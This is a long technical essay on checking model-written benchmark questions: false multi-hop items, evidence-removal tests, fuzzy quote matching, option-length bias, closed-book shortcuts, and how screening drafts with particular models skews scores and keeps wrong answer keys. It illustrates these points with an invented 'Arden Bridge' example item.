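The problem predates model-written questions, as HotpotQA showed. Shen and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Sewon Min and others whose title is its conclusion, *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Lee and colleagues say that many of the established human-written sets allow shortcuts.

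The Arden document from the chunking example contains such a shortcut. The question "Which trade's methods left the county with its bill for rusted rivets?" seems to need two chunks, but the first chunk mentions only one trade, shipbuilding, so a model can answer correctly without reading about the bill.

A sounder item needs several candidates for the answer. This one is also invented:

> **Passage 1:** The Arden Bridge opened in 1931. Its designer, Ines Falk, had trained as a shipbuilder.
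>
> **Passage 2:** Four engineers opened welding schools after the war: Karl Brandt in Selby, Ines Falk in Tollmere, Ada Moss in Wick and Jon Reyes in Harrow.
>
> **Question:** In which town did the designer of the Arden Bridge open a welding school?
>
> **Options:** A. Selby; B. Tollmere; C. Wick; D. Harrow
>
> **Key:** B

The bridge entity is Ines Falk. Passage 1 identifies her as the designer, and passage 2 gives the town. Small changes can turn this into a false multi-hop item:

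- **A leaked middle fact.** If the question says "Ines Falk, the designer of the Arden Bridge", passage 2 is enough.
- **One sufficient passage.** If passage 2 mentions only Falk's school, a model will pick Tollmere without knowing who designed the bridge.
- **Two glued questions.** "Who designed the Arden Bridge, and where did Karl Brandt open a school?" needs both passages, but neither answer helps with the other and no final step combines them.

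Some recent projects put these distinctions into their prompts. The checker in *CoverSynth* (2026) checks whether a question gives away a linking entity, and the one in *AgentHop* (2026) checks whether one paper would be enough and whether the answer merely puts two unrelated facts side by side. Loosely worded rules can let through questions that need only one document. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the prompt for writing multiple-choice questions from two Korean legal documents requires that document A alone is not enough and that A and B together are, so a question that document B answers by itself meets both conditions.

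In one small study, human reviewers judged most model-written multi-hop questions to be good. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for systems that query both software interfaces and documents, had annotators check 60 questions from each of two sets for connected reasoning as opposed to shortcuts. They rated 87% of the first sample and 96% of the second as high quality. With only 60 questions, the true figure for the first set could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 93%. The annotators agreed with each other only 77% of the time on that set, so even people find this hard to judge by reading.

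### Removing the evidence

A more direct test is to remove passages and see whether a model can still answer. Suppose a model answers the welding-school item 20 times with both passages, 20 times with each passage alone and 20 times with neither, and the options are shuffled each time. It gets 20 right with both passages, 4 with passage 1 alone, 6 with passage 2 alone and 5 with neither. Guessing would give about 5, so this model needs both passages and the item passes.

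Repeating the test matters because a guesser has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt. With only one attempt under each of the three reduced conditions, it would get at least one right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), so a developer would reject more than half of the sound items. Adding a "can't tell" option would also reduce guessing.

The table covers all 16 possible patterns. "Right" means clearly more often than chance.

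| Both passages | Passage 1 only | Passage 2 only | Neither | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model needs both passages. Keep the item. |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Passage 1 contains the answer or rules out the distractors. |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The question leaks the bridge entity, or passage 2 has only one candidate. |
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Either passage is enough, probably because they repeat the same fact. |
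| Right | Either | Either | Right | The model knows the answer or can guess it from the wording. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The key is wrong, the passages don't support it, or the item is too hard for this model. A person should check. |
| Wrong | At least one of these three is right | | | The full evidence leads the model away from the key. The passages may conflict, or the key may be wrong or out of date. |

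The fifth row includes cases where a model answers correctly from memory, is misled into a wrong answer by either passage alone, and answers correctly again when given both. Without the no-passage condition, these cases look like passes.

*Demystifying deep search* (2025) applies a test of this kind to the questions it builds from Wikipedia. A model must fail to answer correctly whenever any single piece of evidence in the chain is removed. People then try each question with and without the evidence, which takes two to three minutes per question. Checking 1,000 questions would take 33 to 50 hours, which is practical for a benchmark that many people will use.

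Removing text can also disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. *REALHOP* (2026) therefore adds a control in which comparable background text disappears instead. Its measure, the behavioral necessity rate, uses only questions that the model answers correctly with everything in place:

necessity rate = questions the model can no longer answer after the removal / questions it answered correctly before

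If a model answers 80 questions correctly and removing the claimed evidence makes it miss 60 of them, the rate is 75%. If removing background text instead makes it miss 8, about 10 percentage points of that 75% may be due to the disruption of removing text rather than to the missing evidence.

Even with a control, the test only shows which passages one model needs, and a model with more knowledge might need fewer. It also can't detect glued questions, because removing either passage takes away half of the answer. Someone still has to check that the steps connect.

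It can also reject questions that are useful for testing search. *CoverSynth* gives the example of a question that contains an acronym. One passage spells out the acronym, and another states the relevant rule using only the full name. A model that already has the second passage may answer from it alone, but a system that has to search for that passage needs the first one to know what to look for. *CoverSynth* counts this as a real dependency, which makes sense for a search benchmark but not for one that gives the model the passages.

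### Making the writer declare the dependency

A developer can also require the question writer to explain the chain when it writes the item. For *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 6,211 questions, each about one of 494 research papers. For a multi-hop question, the model has to provide evidence from at least two sections of the paper, with two or three alternative quotations from each where possible, and write one sentence on how the hops connect. For the welding-school item, that sentence could be "Passage 1 identifies the designer as Ines Falk, and passage 2 gives the town where Falk opened a school."

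This makes an item easier to review and allows partial credit. A tested model covers a section by citing any one of that section's accepted quotations, and covering two of three sections scores 0.667. In a test of eight models on 100 questions of all types, each model's average coverage on the multi-hop questions fell between 0.54 and 0.96.

But the declaration is only the writer's own account of its question. In the published code, the minimum of two sections appears in a field's description, which the model receives as an instruction, but the field accepts a list of any length. Even listing two sections doesn't prove that both are necessary, because research papers repeat their main results. Suppose a question asks how much a new method improved on the baseline, and the writer cites one section for the baseline and another for the new score. A single sentence in the abstract may give the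 whole answer, that accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. A model that cites only that sentence would answer correctly but get no credit for coverage.

Imran and Solanky spot-checked some items, but no independent readers validated a sample. The form does list the sections to take out, so the removal test is easy to run. If a model still answers correctly after one of those sections is removed from the paper, the question didn't need it.

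## Which checks find a wrong, unclear or guessable question?

A question can require every passage and still have a wrong answer key, two right answers or options that give the answer away. The table lists the main faults, with examples based on the invented Arden document.

| Fault | Example | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported key | The key says that Ines Falk trained as an architect. | Compare the key with the quoted evidence. |
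| Second correct option | The options include both "shipbuilding" and "a maritime trade". | Judge each option separately. |
| Ambiguity | "How much does the Arden Bridge cost?" could mean to build or to maintain. | Ask several readers what it means. |
| Unstated context | "What did she use to join the plates?" | Read the question without the document. |
| Duplication | Two items ask when the bridge opened. | Compare the questions' embeddings. |
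| Answerable from memory | The item is about the Golden Gate Bridge instead. | Test a model without the document. |
| Answerable from the options | Only the key comes with an explanation. | Test a model without the question. |

### Keys the source doesn't support

*YourBench* filters items by comparing their quotations with the source. The comparison is approximate, so a missing comma doesn't disqualify an item. For a quotation q and a stretch of source text s, the score is:

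match(q, s) = 2L / (|q| + |s|)

L is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and |q| and |s| are the lengths of the two texts. The program finds the best match score for each of an item's quotations, averages these scores, and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85.

Suppose a writer quotes the sentence "Tolls paid for the bridge's upkeep until 1968." but types 1988. Of the 46 characters, 45 still match, so the score is 2 × 45 / (46 + 46) = 0.98, and the item passes with the wrong year. A stricter formula elsewhere in *YourBench* counts only the longest unbroken run of matching characters, but it gives 0.93, which also passes. Because the scores are averaged, a largely invented quotation that scores 0.60 can also pass alongside two exact ones, since the average is 0.87.

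The formula includes neither the question nor the key, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the answer follows from the quotation.

Annotators in the human audit judged about 15% of the 2,000 questions invalid, even though all of them had passed the automatic filter. They saw the passage, the summary, the question, the answer and the quotations, but not the distractors, and their criteria did not cover whether the recorded answer was correct. The 85% validity rate is therefore a poor guide to how many multiple-choice items have a wrong key or a second right option.

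The annotators also agreed less than the published figure suggests. They scored 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. If about 85% of individual ratings were "valid", a score of 0.71 means two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of questions. Two people who said "valid" at random 85% of the time would agree on about 75%.

Requiring the model to explain each answer can expose some wrong answer keys early. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 505 questions from two textbooks and a set of course materials, with a rationale for every key. When the model couldn't write a coherent rationale, the answer was often wrong or invented.

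Other wrong keys show up only after testing. Strong models should get a sound item right more often than weak ones. An item's discrimination is the correlation, across models, between getting that item right and the score on the other items. Suppose six models score 90, 85, 80, 70, 65 and 60 on the other items. If only the top three get the item right, its discrimination is 0.93. If the key is wrong and only the bottom two models choose it, the discrimination is −0.82. A negative value doesn't prove that the key is wrong, but it's a good reason for a person to check the item. This check misses a wrong key when the strong models make the same mistake as the writer.

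### Do unsound items make a weaker test?

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used discrimination to compare models as question writers. The models wrote from "domain cards" instead of documents. Each card listed topics, terms and requirements taken from an existing benchmark in computer science, mathematics, medicine or theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). Six models wrote questions for all nine versions of the test, with quotas for difficulty and format. Ten to twelve models answered the questions.

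The writers produced 16,669 items. Software rejected those that broke the format rules, and a model checked a subset for bad wording, ambiguity and wrong answer keys. For each item it checked, the model was given the answer key and a sample of the tested models' answers. Filtering removed about 11% of the items, leaving 14,893.

| Writer | Items rejected | Mean discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
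| GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Across the six writers, the two columns have a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many sets look hard because their items are ambiguous or wrong, and that this noise makes it harder to tell good models from bad ones. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation weakens to −0.15 without GPT-5-mini.

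A writer's quality also varies by subject and language. Qwen3-Next is last in both columns, but its computer science items in Chinese had the highest discrimination of the six writers (0.434), and 5.0% of them were rejected. Llama 4 Maverick had 6.4% of its computer science items rejected in English and 23.9% in Chinese.

Models' skill at writing questions was only loosely related to their skill at answering them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37. The writing score rose with discrimination and fell with each rejected item and each item with negative discrimination. At most eight models both wrote and answered questions, so the true relationship could be much stronger or absent. Developers still have reason not to assume that the model with the highest test scores will write the best questions.

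### Options that are also right

To find a second correct answer, a checker has to examine the distractors as well as the key. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EPIQAL*, did this for questions about epidemiology. They sampled 500 articles from the journal *PLOS Neglected Tropical Diseases* and had Qwen3-30B write three sets of items:

- **EpiQAL-A** has 475 items on facts stated in the article, such as which outcome the World Health Organization recommends for judging drugs against intestinal worms. The distractors are facts from the same article that apply to a different group, place or role. Some items have several correct options.
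- **EpiQAL-B** has 478 items that combine several findings. One asks which immune response in the nervous system best distinguishes dogs that survive rabies from those that die. Some distractors reverse cause and effect, and others attach a sound conclusion to the wrong subject.
- **EpiQAL-C** has 479 items about conclusions from the article's Discussion section, which the tested model doesn't see. It has to reach the conclusion from the rest of the article. Many distractors are speculation or limitations that the article mentions.

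Three models from other families (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and GLM-4.5-Air) checked whether each option's label as right or wrong fitted the evidence, without solving the question themselves. Each model voted three times, giving nine votes per option. The program rejected options with fewer than five votes to keep them, sent those with exactly five to a person, and accepted those with six or more. It discarded an item if none of its correct options survived. EpiQAL-B and C then went through a difficulty screen.

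| | EpiQAL-A | EpiQAL-B | EpiQAL-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options accepted automatically | 86.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% |
| Options rejected automatically | 9.8% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Options sent to a person | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Items with every option accepted | 65.0% | 78.0% | 67.6% |
| Items discarded | 3.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Human rating of answer correctness (1–3) | 2.86 | 2.81 | 2.92 |
| Human rating of distractors (1–3) | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.56 |
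| Human rating of clarity (1–3) | 2.77 | 2.65 | 2.51 |

One question asks which two species of *Acanthamoeba*, a single-celled organism, a study used. The key is "A. castellanii & A. polyphaga", and one distractor names the same two species in reverse order. All nine votes were to reject that distractor, although a simple text comparison would not have matched it to the key. But all nine were to accept the other distractor, "A. castellanii & A. spp.". Because "spp." means unspecified species of the same genus, this option is vague rather than clearly false. Removing the reversed option left only two choices, so a guesser would be right half the time.

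The nine votes come from asking three models three times each, so they are not independent. An option passes with six votes if two models keep it every time, even if the third always rejects it. Repeated votes show how consistent each model is, but only another model or a person can add a new view. Sending a person every option that one model consistently rejects would make better use of the disagreement.

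Three computer science PhD students with biomedical training scored 120 finished items, 40 from each set. All three gave the same score 48–69% of the time, but they agreed on whether an item was at least acceptable more than 91% of the time. An epidemiology professor, who is a co-author and helped design the benchmark, scored 30 of the items and nearly always agreed with the students' majority on whether an item was acceptable. Because people rated only finished items, the ratings don't measure how many sound options the checkers threw away.

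### Ambiguity, and where model checkers fail

People often disagree about whether a question is ambiguous. Two raters reviewed 146 of the BenchBench items and agreed 97.3% of the time on whether an item had a fatal flaw. But at least one rater flagged only five items (3.4%), and both flagged only one of those. In their detailed scores, they agreed no better than chance on whether the answer key was correct, and worse than chance on ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the raters using the scale differently and giving mostly high scores.

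A document's authors may be the best judges of questions about it. In *Savaal*, Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues (2025) asked 76 researchers to rate questions about their own work. GPT-4o wrote half of the questions directly from the full text and the other half using the Savaal system, which lists the document's main ideas, finds three relevant passages for each and then writes the questions. The researchers didn't know which method had produced each question.

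Fifty-five experts gave 1,100 ratings of questions about conference papers. They said that 10.9% of Savaal's questions and 16.7% of the direct ones didn't test understanding. (One passage in the paper swaps these two figures.) The other 21 experts rated 420 questions about their doctoral dissertations, and the gap was wider, at 11.9% for Savaal and 29.0% for the direct questions. They would not have used 21.4% of Savaal's questions and 32.9% of the direct ones in a graduate quiz.

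GPT-4o then rated the same dissertation questions, and its verdicts were very different. It rarely said that a question failed to test understanding or was unusable. On the quality of the options, it was far harsher than the experts and preferred the opposite method:

| Questions with good options, according to | Savaal | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 19% |

Rewriting the instructions, including with an automatic prompt optimizer, didn't bring GPT-4o closer to the experts. Using GPT-4o to improve the options made them harder, but also so ambiguous that experts liked them less, and Noorbakhsh and colleagues dropped the step.

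GPT-4o is now an old model, and judging how well a question tests understanding is harder than checking one option against an article, so the newer checkers used for EpiQAL may be much more reliable at their narrower task. But EpiQAL's human ratings don't test this directly, because people didn't independently label the options that the checkers had voted on. In BenchBench, people tended to find more fatal flaws in items from writers that had more items rejected, but with only six writers, the correlation of 0.46 has a plausible range of −0.57 to 1.

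### Questions that rely on missing context

Question writers often mention the source even when told not to. Ermilov told GPT-5.2 not to use phrases such as "according to the chapter", but 55 of the 505 questions referred to the chapter and needed rewriting. A text search finds these phrases. A developer can catch questions with missing context, such as "What did she use to join the plates?", by showing each one to a person or model without the document and asking what else they would need to know to understand it.

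The writer may also have had information that the tested model won't receive. For EpiQAL-B, the writer could use facts from medical knowledge graphs, so the checkers had to judge each option against the article alone. Wei and colleagues later found that only 27 of the 478 items used the extra facts, and none needed those facts to reach the answer.

EpiQAL-C has a weaker safeguard. The checkers read the Discussion section to confirm that it contains the conclusion, and the prompt tells them to ignore that section when they decide whether the rest of the article supports the conclusion. A model may not be able to disregard what it has just read. Running the second check separately, without the Discussion section in the input, would avoid this problem.

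### Duplicates and variety

Overlapping chunks and multiple writers produce many near-identical questions. *YourBench* embeds each question and groups those with a cosine similarity above 0.9. It keeps one question from each group and weights it by the group's size. For example, if six questions ask when the Arden Bridge opened and 94 others are unique, one of the six remains and accounts for 6% of the final score. This saves testing time but doesn't reduce the influence of a writer that repeats itself.

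The grouping method, DBSCAN, can also join questions in a chain. If questions A and B have a similarity of 0.92, and so do B and C, all three can end up in one group even though the similarity between A and C may be as low as 0.69. Questions about different facts could also be grouped together because their wording is similar, such as "When did the Arden Bridge open?" and "When did the Arden Bridge stop charging tolls?" One of them would then be removed.

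Human writers repeat questions too, but perhaps less often than AI. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, experts reviewing questions for an emergency medicine exam found duplicates in 14% of the AI-written set and 7% of the human-written set. The gap was smaller for factual errors (6% against 4%) and for flaws in the writing (37% against 35%).

Removing duplicates doesn't make a narrow set of questions broad. In the audit, o3-mini's questions had low variety, probably because it asked routine questions about facts that were easy to find. But a model can score well on both validity and variety, as DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's questions were 91% valid and had a variety score of 0.80.

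### Questions answerable from memory

A closed-book test gives a model the question and options without the document. Some correct answers will be guesses. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among m options, and its accuracy is a, the share of answers it knows is:

k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options and 55% accuracy, k, the estimated share of answers the model knows, is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. This also includes answers the model worked out from clues in the wording. Already knowing the answers is harmless in a test of general knowledge, but not in a test of reading.

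Some pipelines use the closed-book test as a filter. In *OmniReasoner* (2026), which covers questions about videos, a model tries to answer each question without seeing the video. The pipeline discards any question the model solves with high confidence.

Wei and colleagues ran a closed-book test on 14 models. On EpiQAL-A, the average share of items answered exactly right fell from 78% with the article to 12% without it. The drop was smaller for some models on EpiQAL-B, where GPT-5-mini fell from 53% to 48% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking fell from 70% to 54%. Many EpiQAL-B items therefore test prior knowledge or reasoning from the question more than they test reading.

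The scores on EpiQAL-A are very low partly because the instructions said that a question could have one, several or no correct options. Without the article, Qwen3-32B got none of the items right, whereas picking one option at random would have scored about 31%. The model must have selected no option, or more than one, on most items. A version of the test that requires exactly one answer would show how often a model can guess correctly.

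The same problem affects the options-only test, in which models saw neither the article nor the question. They scored 0–17% on EpiQAL-B, where random guessing would score 21%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the options alone don't reveal the answer, but the scores could also be low because the models declined to guess.

### Questions answerable from the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a more sensitive test in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question, then tested it on items it hadn't trained on. It got 39% on the original MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 61% on the YourBench version. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options because GPT-4 Turbo added distractors, it got 41%, where chance is 10%.

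These results suggest that model-written options contain more clues than human-written ones, though the experiment doesn't identify the clues or show that tested models use them. Without the special training, the same Qwen model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts can therefore miss clues that a trained model would find. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark HellaSwag, is harder for a prompted model to guess from the options, but the trained classifier got 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

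The position of the correct answer is the easiest clue to remove, because shuffling the options is enough. When GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions for Noorbakhsh and colleagues, option B was correct in 73.3% of them.

Length is harder to fix. In Ermilov's first draft, the correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. The prompt may have contributed, because the correct answer was the longest option in two of its three examples. Lengthening 136 distractors reduced the share to 43.2%. Some words were also clues to the answer. "Always" appeared only in distractors (49 times), and "may" appeared only in correct answers (13 times). Replacing "always" with words such as "invariably" did not remove the clue, because those words also appeared only in distractors.

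Human-written exams have a milder version of this problem. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that choosing the longest option gives the correct answer 34.6% of the time on official Spanish exams for health specialists.

The remaining length bias could affect comparisons between models if some models exploit it more than others. Ermilov argues that it shouldn't, because every model sees the same options, but *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found large differences between models on questions about images. Two versions of the open model LLaVA improved by 50–70% when the correct option was the longer one. Stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were less affected but still did better when the correct option was longer.

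Trying to balance the lengths of the options can create a new clue. The prompt in *OmniReasoner* requires four options of nearly equal length, with the correct option neither the longest nor the shortest. If a writer always follows the second rule, a solver can discard the longest and shortest options and guess right half the time. In a fair set of four-option questions, the correct option should be the longest about a quarter of the time.

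Lengthening a distractor can also make it true. *MedQA-MM* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to lengthen one or two distractors when the correct answer is the longest option, with instructions to leave the item unchanged if the model can't do so safely.

A model that answers from the options alone may have worked out the question rather than used a superficial clue. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options, though they may have remembered some of them because the benchmarks were established. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also found a mix of superficial shortcuts and less troubling strategies. Reasoning before answering improved models' scores in 27 of 36 cases with the full question, but in only 15 with the options alone.

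If a model can answer an item from the options alone, that is a reason to inspect the item before deciding whether to delete it. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for shortcuts using a majority vote of three models, which reduces the effect of one model's quirks. Items that models could solve from the options alone were also much easier in normal testing. But once the toolkit accounted for how the models had solved them, the items with real shortcuts were slightly harder than the rest.

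Withholding the options removes these clues. The tested model writes its own answer, and a judge compares it with the key. On difficult maths problems, Chandak and colleagues found that even a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with software that checks answers by rule (0.97, where 1 is perfect), whereas multiple-choice results agreed poorly (0.26). Withholding the options can also affect comparisons between models. In *From Small to Large*, the average gap between small models and their larger counterparts grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points without them. The question must have one clear answer without the options, which rules out items such as "Which of these statements is true?"

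## What happens when questions are kept because certain models fail them?

A clearly worded question with a correct answer key and no giveaway options is still useless for comparing strong models if they all answer it correctly, because it adds the same amount to every score. Many developers therefore use difficulty screening, in which they give each draft question to one or more models and discard or rewrite the ones those models get right.

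*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, is a prominent example. Its makers wanted harder questions because models had scored above 90% on MMLU. They tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). GPT-4o then scored 2.7% on the finished exam. That low score reflects both the difficulty of the questions and the way they were chosen.

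### Why a screening model loses points

Suppose two equally able models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their successes are unrelated. A developer keeps only the 400 questions that the first model failed. If both models repeat their earlier answers, the first scores 0% and the second scores 60% (240 of 400), even though they are equally able.

In practice, models' failures overlap. Suppose the second model solves 80% of the items that the first one solved but only 30% of those it failed. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, but it scores 30% on the screened set. Both models' scores have dropped, and the first model is still at a disadvantage. Screening with one model can therefore also lower the scores of related models, and the more alike the models are, the larger the drop.

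A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the first model always solves 400 of the items, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 400 half the time. Its average is again 60%. In a single screening attempt, it fails the 200 items it never solves and about 200 of the uncertain ones. On a second attempt at the roughly 400 items it failed, it scores about 25%, because it solves about half of the uncertain ones.

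Sampling more answers or using more models can reduce the effect, depending on the rule. The table again assumes that the models' successes are unrelated, so the outsider always scores 60%.

| Screening rule | Items kept | Screening model's score | Equally able outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with fixed answers: keep what it fails | 400 | 0% | 60% |
| One model with varying answers: keep what it fails in one attempt | 400 | 25% | 60% |
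| Same model: drop only what it solves ten times out of ten | 600 | 33% | 60% |
| Same model: keep only what it fails ten times out of ten | 200 | 0% | 60% |
| Four models with fixed answers: drop what at least two solve | 179 | 21% | 60% |
| Four models with fixed answers: drop only what all four solve | 870 | 54% | 60% |

Repeated sampling helps only if the developer uses it to remove the items a model reliably solves. Keeping only the items the model reliably fails brings its score back to zero. Filtering against a pool of equally able models penalizes them equally, but it still favors every model outside the pool, including those released later.

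A model can also fail a question once that it usually gets right. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built 544 prompts from simple questions that some model had already missed. The best five of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed four times in a row 89% of the time, so occasional slips could explain most of the drop. Such questions suit Kelly and colleagues, who set out to measure reliability, but a developer who wants hard questions and screens with one attempt will keep many that the model can normally solve.

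### Wrong keys survive the screen

When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the screening model solves 90% of the other 950. It fails 95 questions with correct keys and, unless it makes the same mistakes as the writer, is also marked wrong on all 50 with wrong keys. Keeping only the questions it failed raises the share with wrong keys from 5% to 34%.

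A better screening model leaves a higher share of bad items. If it solves 98% of the sound items, only 19 of them remain with the 50 bad ones, and a perfect model could score no more than 28% on the screened set. A low error rate in the draft set therefore doesn't ensure a low error rate after screening.

Researchers ran into these problems before models wrote whole benchmarks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing datasets with 18 language models, one at a time. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the items and removed the items those classifiers usually got right. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining items.

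The MNLI dataset tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Most models scored 80–90% on the full set, but after screening with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. The ranking also changed with the choice of screening model. Some of this change was noise, because the scores had bunched together between 35% and 45%. But noise doesn't explain why models that shared base weights with the screening model almost always fell in the ranking and never rose. These models had each had their own later training, so the penalty applied even to models that shared only part of their training with the screening model.

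Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and they disagreed more about the items left after screening with a stronger model. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They thought a varied pool of screening models might reduce the unfairness and the unstable rankings, but not this problem. They also advised against using the screening model's score to show how hard the set is. Their models were far weaker than today's, but the selection effect doesn't depend on that.

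### Rewriting easy questions instead of dropping them

Wei and colleagues screened EpiQAL-B and EpiQAL-C, the two sets that test reasoning, with GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Phi-4-mini. They gave each model's answer a difficulty score:

difficulty = 1 − (0.3 × F1 + 0.7 × EM)

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model selects exactly the right options and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit when the model selects the right option along with wrong ones. An item counts as easy if the average over the four models is below 0.2.

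This rule is the most lenient in the table above. Each item has one right option, so a model that selects it plus one wrong option has an F1 of 0.67 and a difficulty of 0.8. Even if the other three models are perfect, the average is 0.2 and the item passes. An item counts as easy only if all four models get it exactly right, so a mistake by Phi-4-mini alone makes it count as hard.

Wei and colleagues rewrote the easy items, up to three times each. A model replaced a key term with a description based on a web search, so "cutaneous leishmaniasis" became a skin disorder that sandflies spread. Of the 161 easy items in EpiQAL-B, 49 reached the threshold after rewriting. Some of these may have reached it because a model made a mistake on a later attempt. The other 112 stayed in the benchmark anyway, which limits the selection effect.

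Rewriting also affected some models more than others. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues applied all three rounds to every EpiQAL-C item. The four models' average only fell from 61.3% to 59.0%, but Qwen3-32B fell from 68.6% to 63.0%, while GPT-5-mini rose from 59.5% to 60.1%. Qwen's lead over GPT-5-mini shrank from about nine points to three, although the articles and options hadn't changed. By the third round, some descriptions were so detailed that they probably supplied useful knowledge.

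All four screening models also appear in the published results, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, has the highest score on EpiQAL-B. Any penalty from screening was too small to keep it from first place. Measuring that penalty would require scores on the original wording from both the screening models and other models, but the rewriting experiment covered only the four screening models.

### Screening with the writer's relatives

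Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek models to write, screen and check the problems in *AutoCodeBench*, a set of 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a solution first, then the tests and the problem description. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a weaker model, attempted each problem ten times, and the researchers discarded the problems it solved every time. This removed about 25% of the Python problems. DeepSeek-R1 then looked for tests that didn't match the problem descriptions.

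Chou and colleagues thought that a DeepSeek writer and checker might favour DeepSeek models, and that a DeepSeek screening model would put them at a disadvantage. To see whether the screening offset any advantage, they tracked five models' scores on a sample of 3,600 problems.

| Model | Before screening | After removing easy problems | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
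| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

They conclude that screening hurt the smaller Qwen model more than the DeepSeek models, because it lost the most points. But a weaker model always loses more points when a developer removes problems that every model solves. Suppose the screen removed 290 of every 1,000 problems, and all five models could solve those 290. Gemini's score would fall from 514 out of 1,000 (51.4%) to 224 out of 710 (31.5%), and Qwen's from 399 out of 1,000 (39.9%) to 109 out of 710 (15.4%). This assumption predicts every score in the middle column to within two points, except o3's.

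On the same assumption, o3 would have scored 24.5%, but it scored 28.1%. It had probably failed more of the problems that the screening model found easy, so its score fell less when they were removed, and it overtook DeepSeek-V3. That fits the selection effect. However, Gemini's drop matches the prediction as closely as DeepSeek-V3's does, so the evidence for a penalty specific to the DeepSeek family is weak.

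The last column can also be explained by supposing that the check removed a fifth of the remaining problems and that no model could solve any of those. Every score would then rise by a quarter, which predicts all five final scores to within a point. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most points, but there is no clear sign that it favoured itself as the checker. The rise is also what one would expect if screening had left behind many broken problems. Some remained even after the check. Human annotators judged 12.4% of the problems they reviewed faulty, most often because the description left out something the tests needed, such as the name of a class.

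A screening model can also be better at some subjects than others. Claude Opus 4 solved 40% of the finished Python problems but 80% of those in Elixir, a less common language. Chou and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was too weak in such languages to filter out easy problems. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4 also solved 75% of the problems in C#, which they class as a popular language.

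A shorter version keeps 1,586 of the hardest problems, ranked by how many tested models had solved them, and leaves out those with fewer than two successes. This spreads the screening over many models, but not evenly across model families. Qwen models account for 17 of the 45 results on the published list, so problems that suit Qwen were more likely to count as easy.

### When the writer is also screened and tested

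*SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a person's body movements in video from a camera the person wears. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 3,928 candidate questions from written descriptions of the videos. It also screened the questions, along with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and InternVL3-78B, and was one of the models tested.

The screening models answered without seeing the video, and the researchers removed any question that at least two got right. This cut 45.9% of the candidates and left 2,127 for a person to review. The finished benchmark has 1,632 questions.

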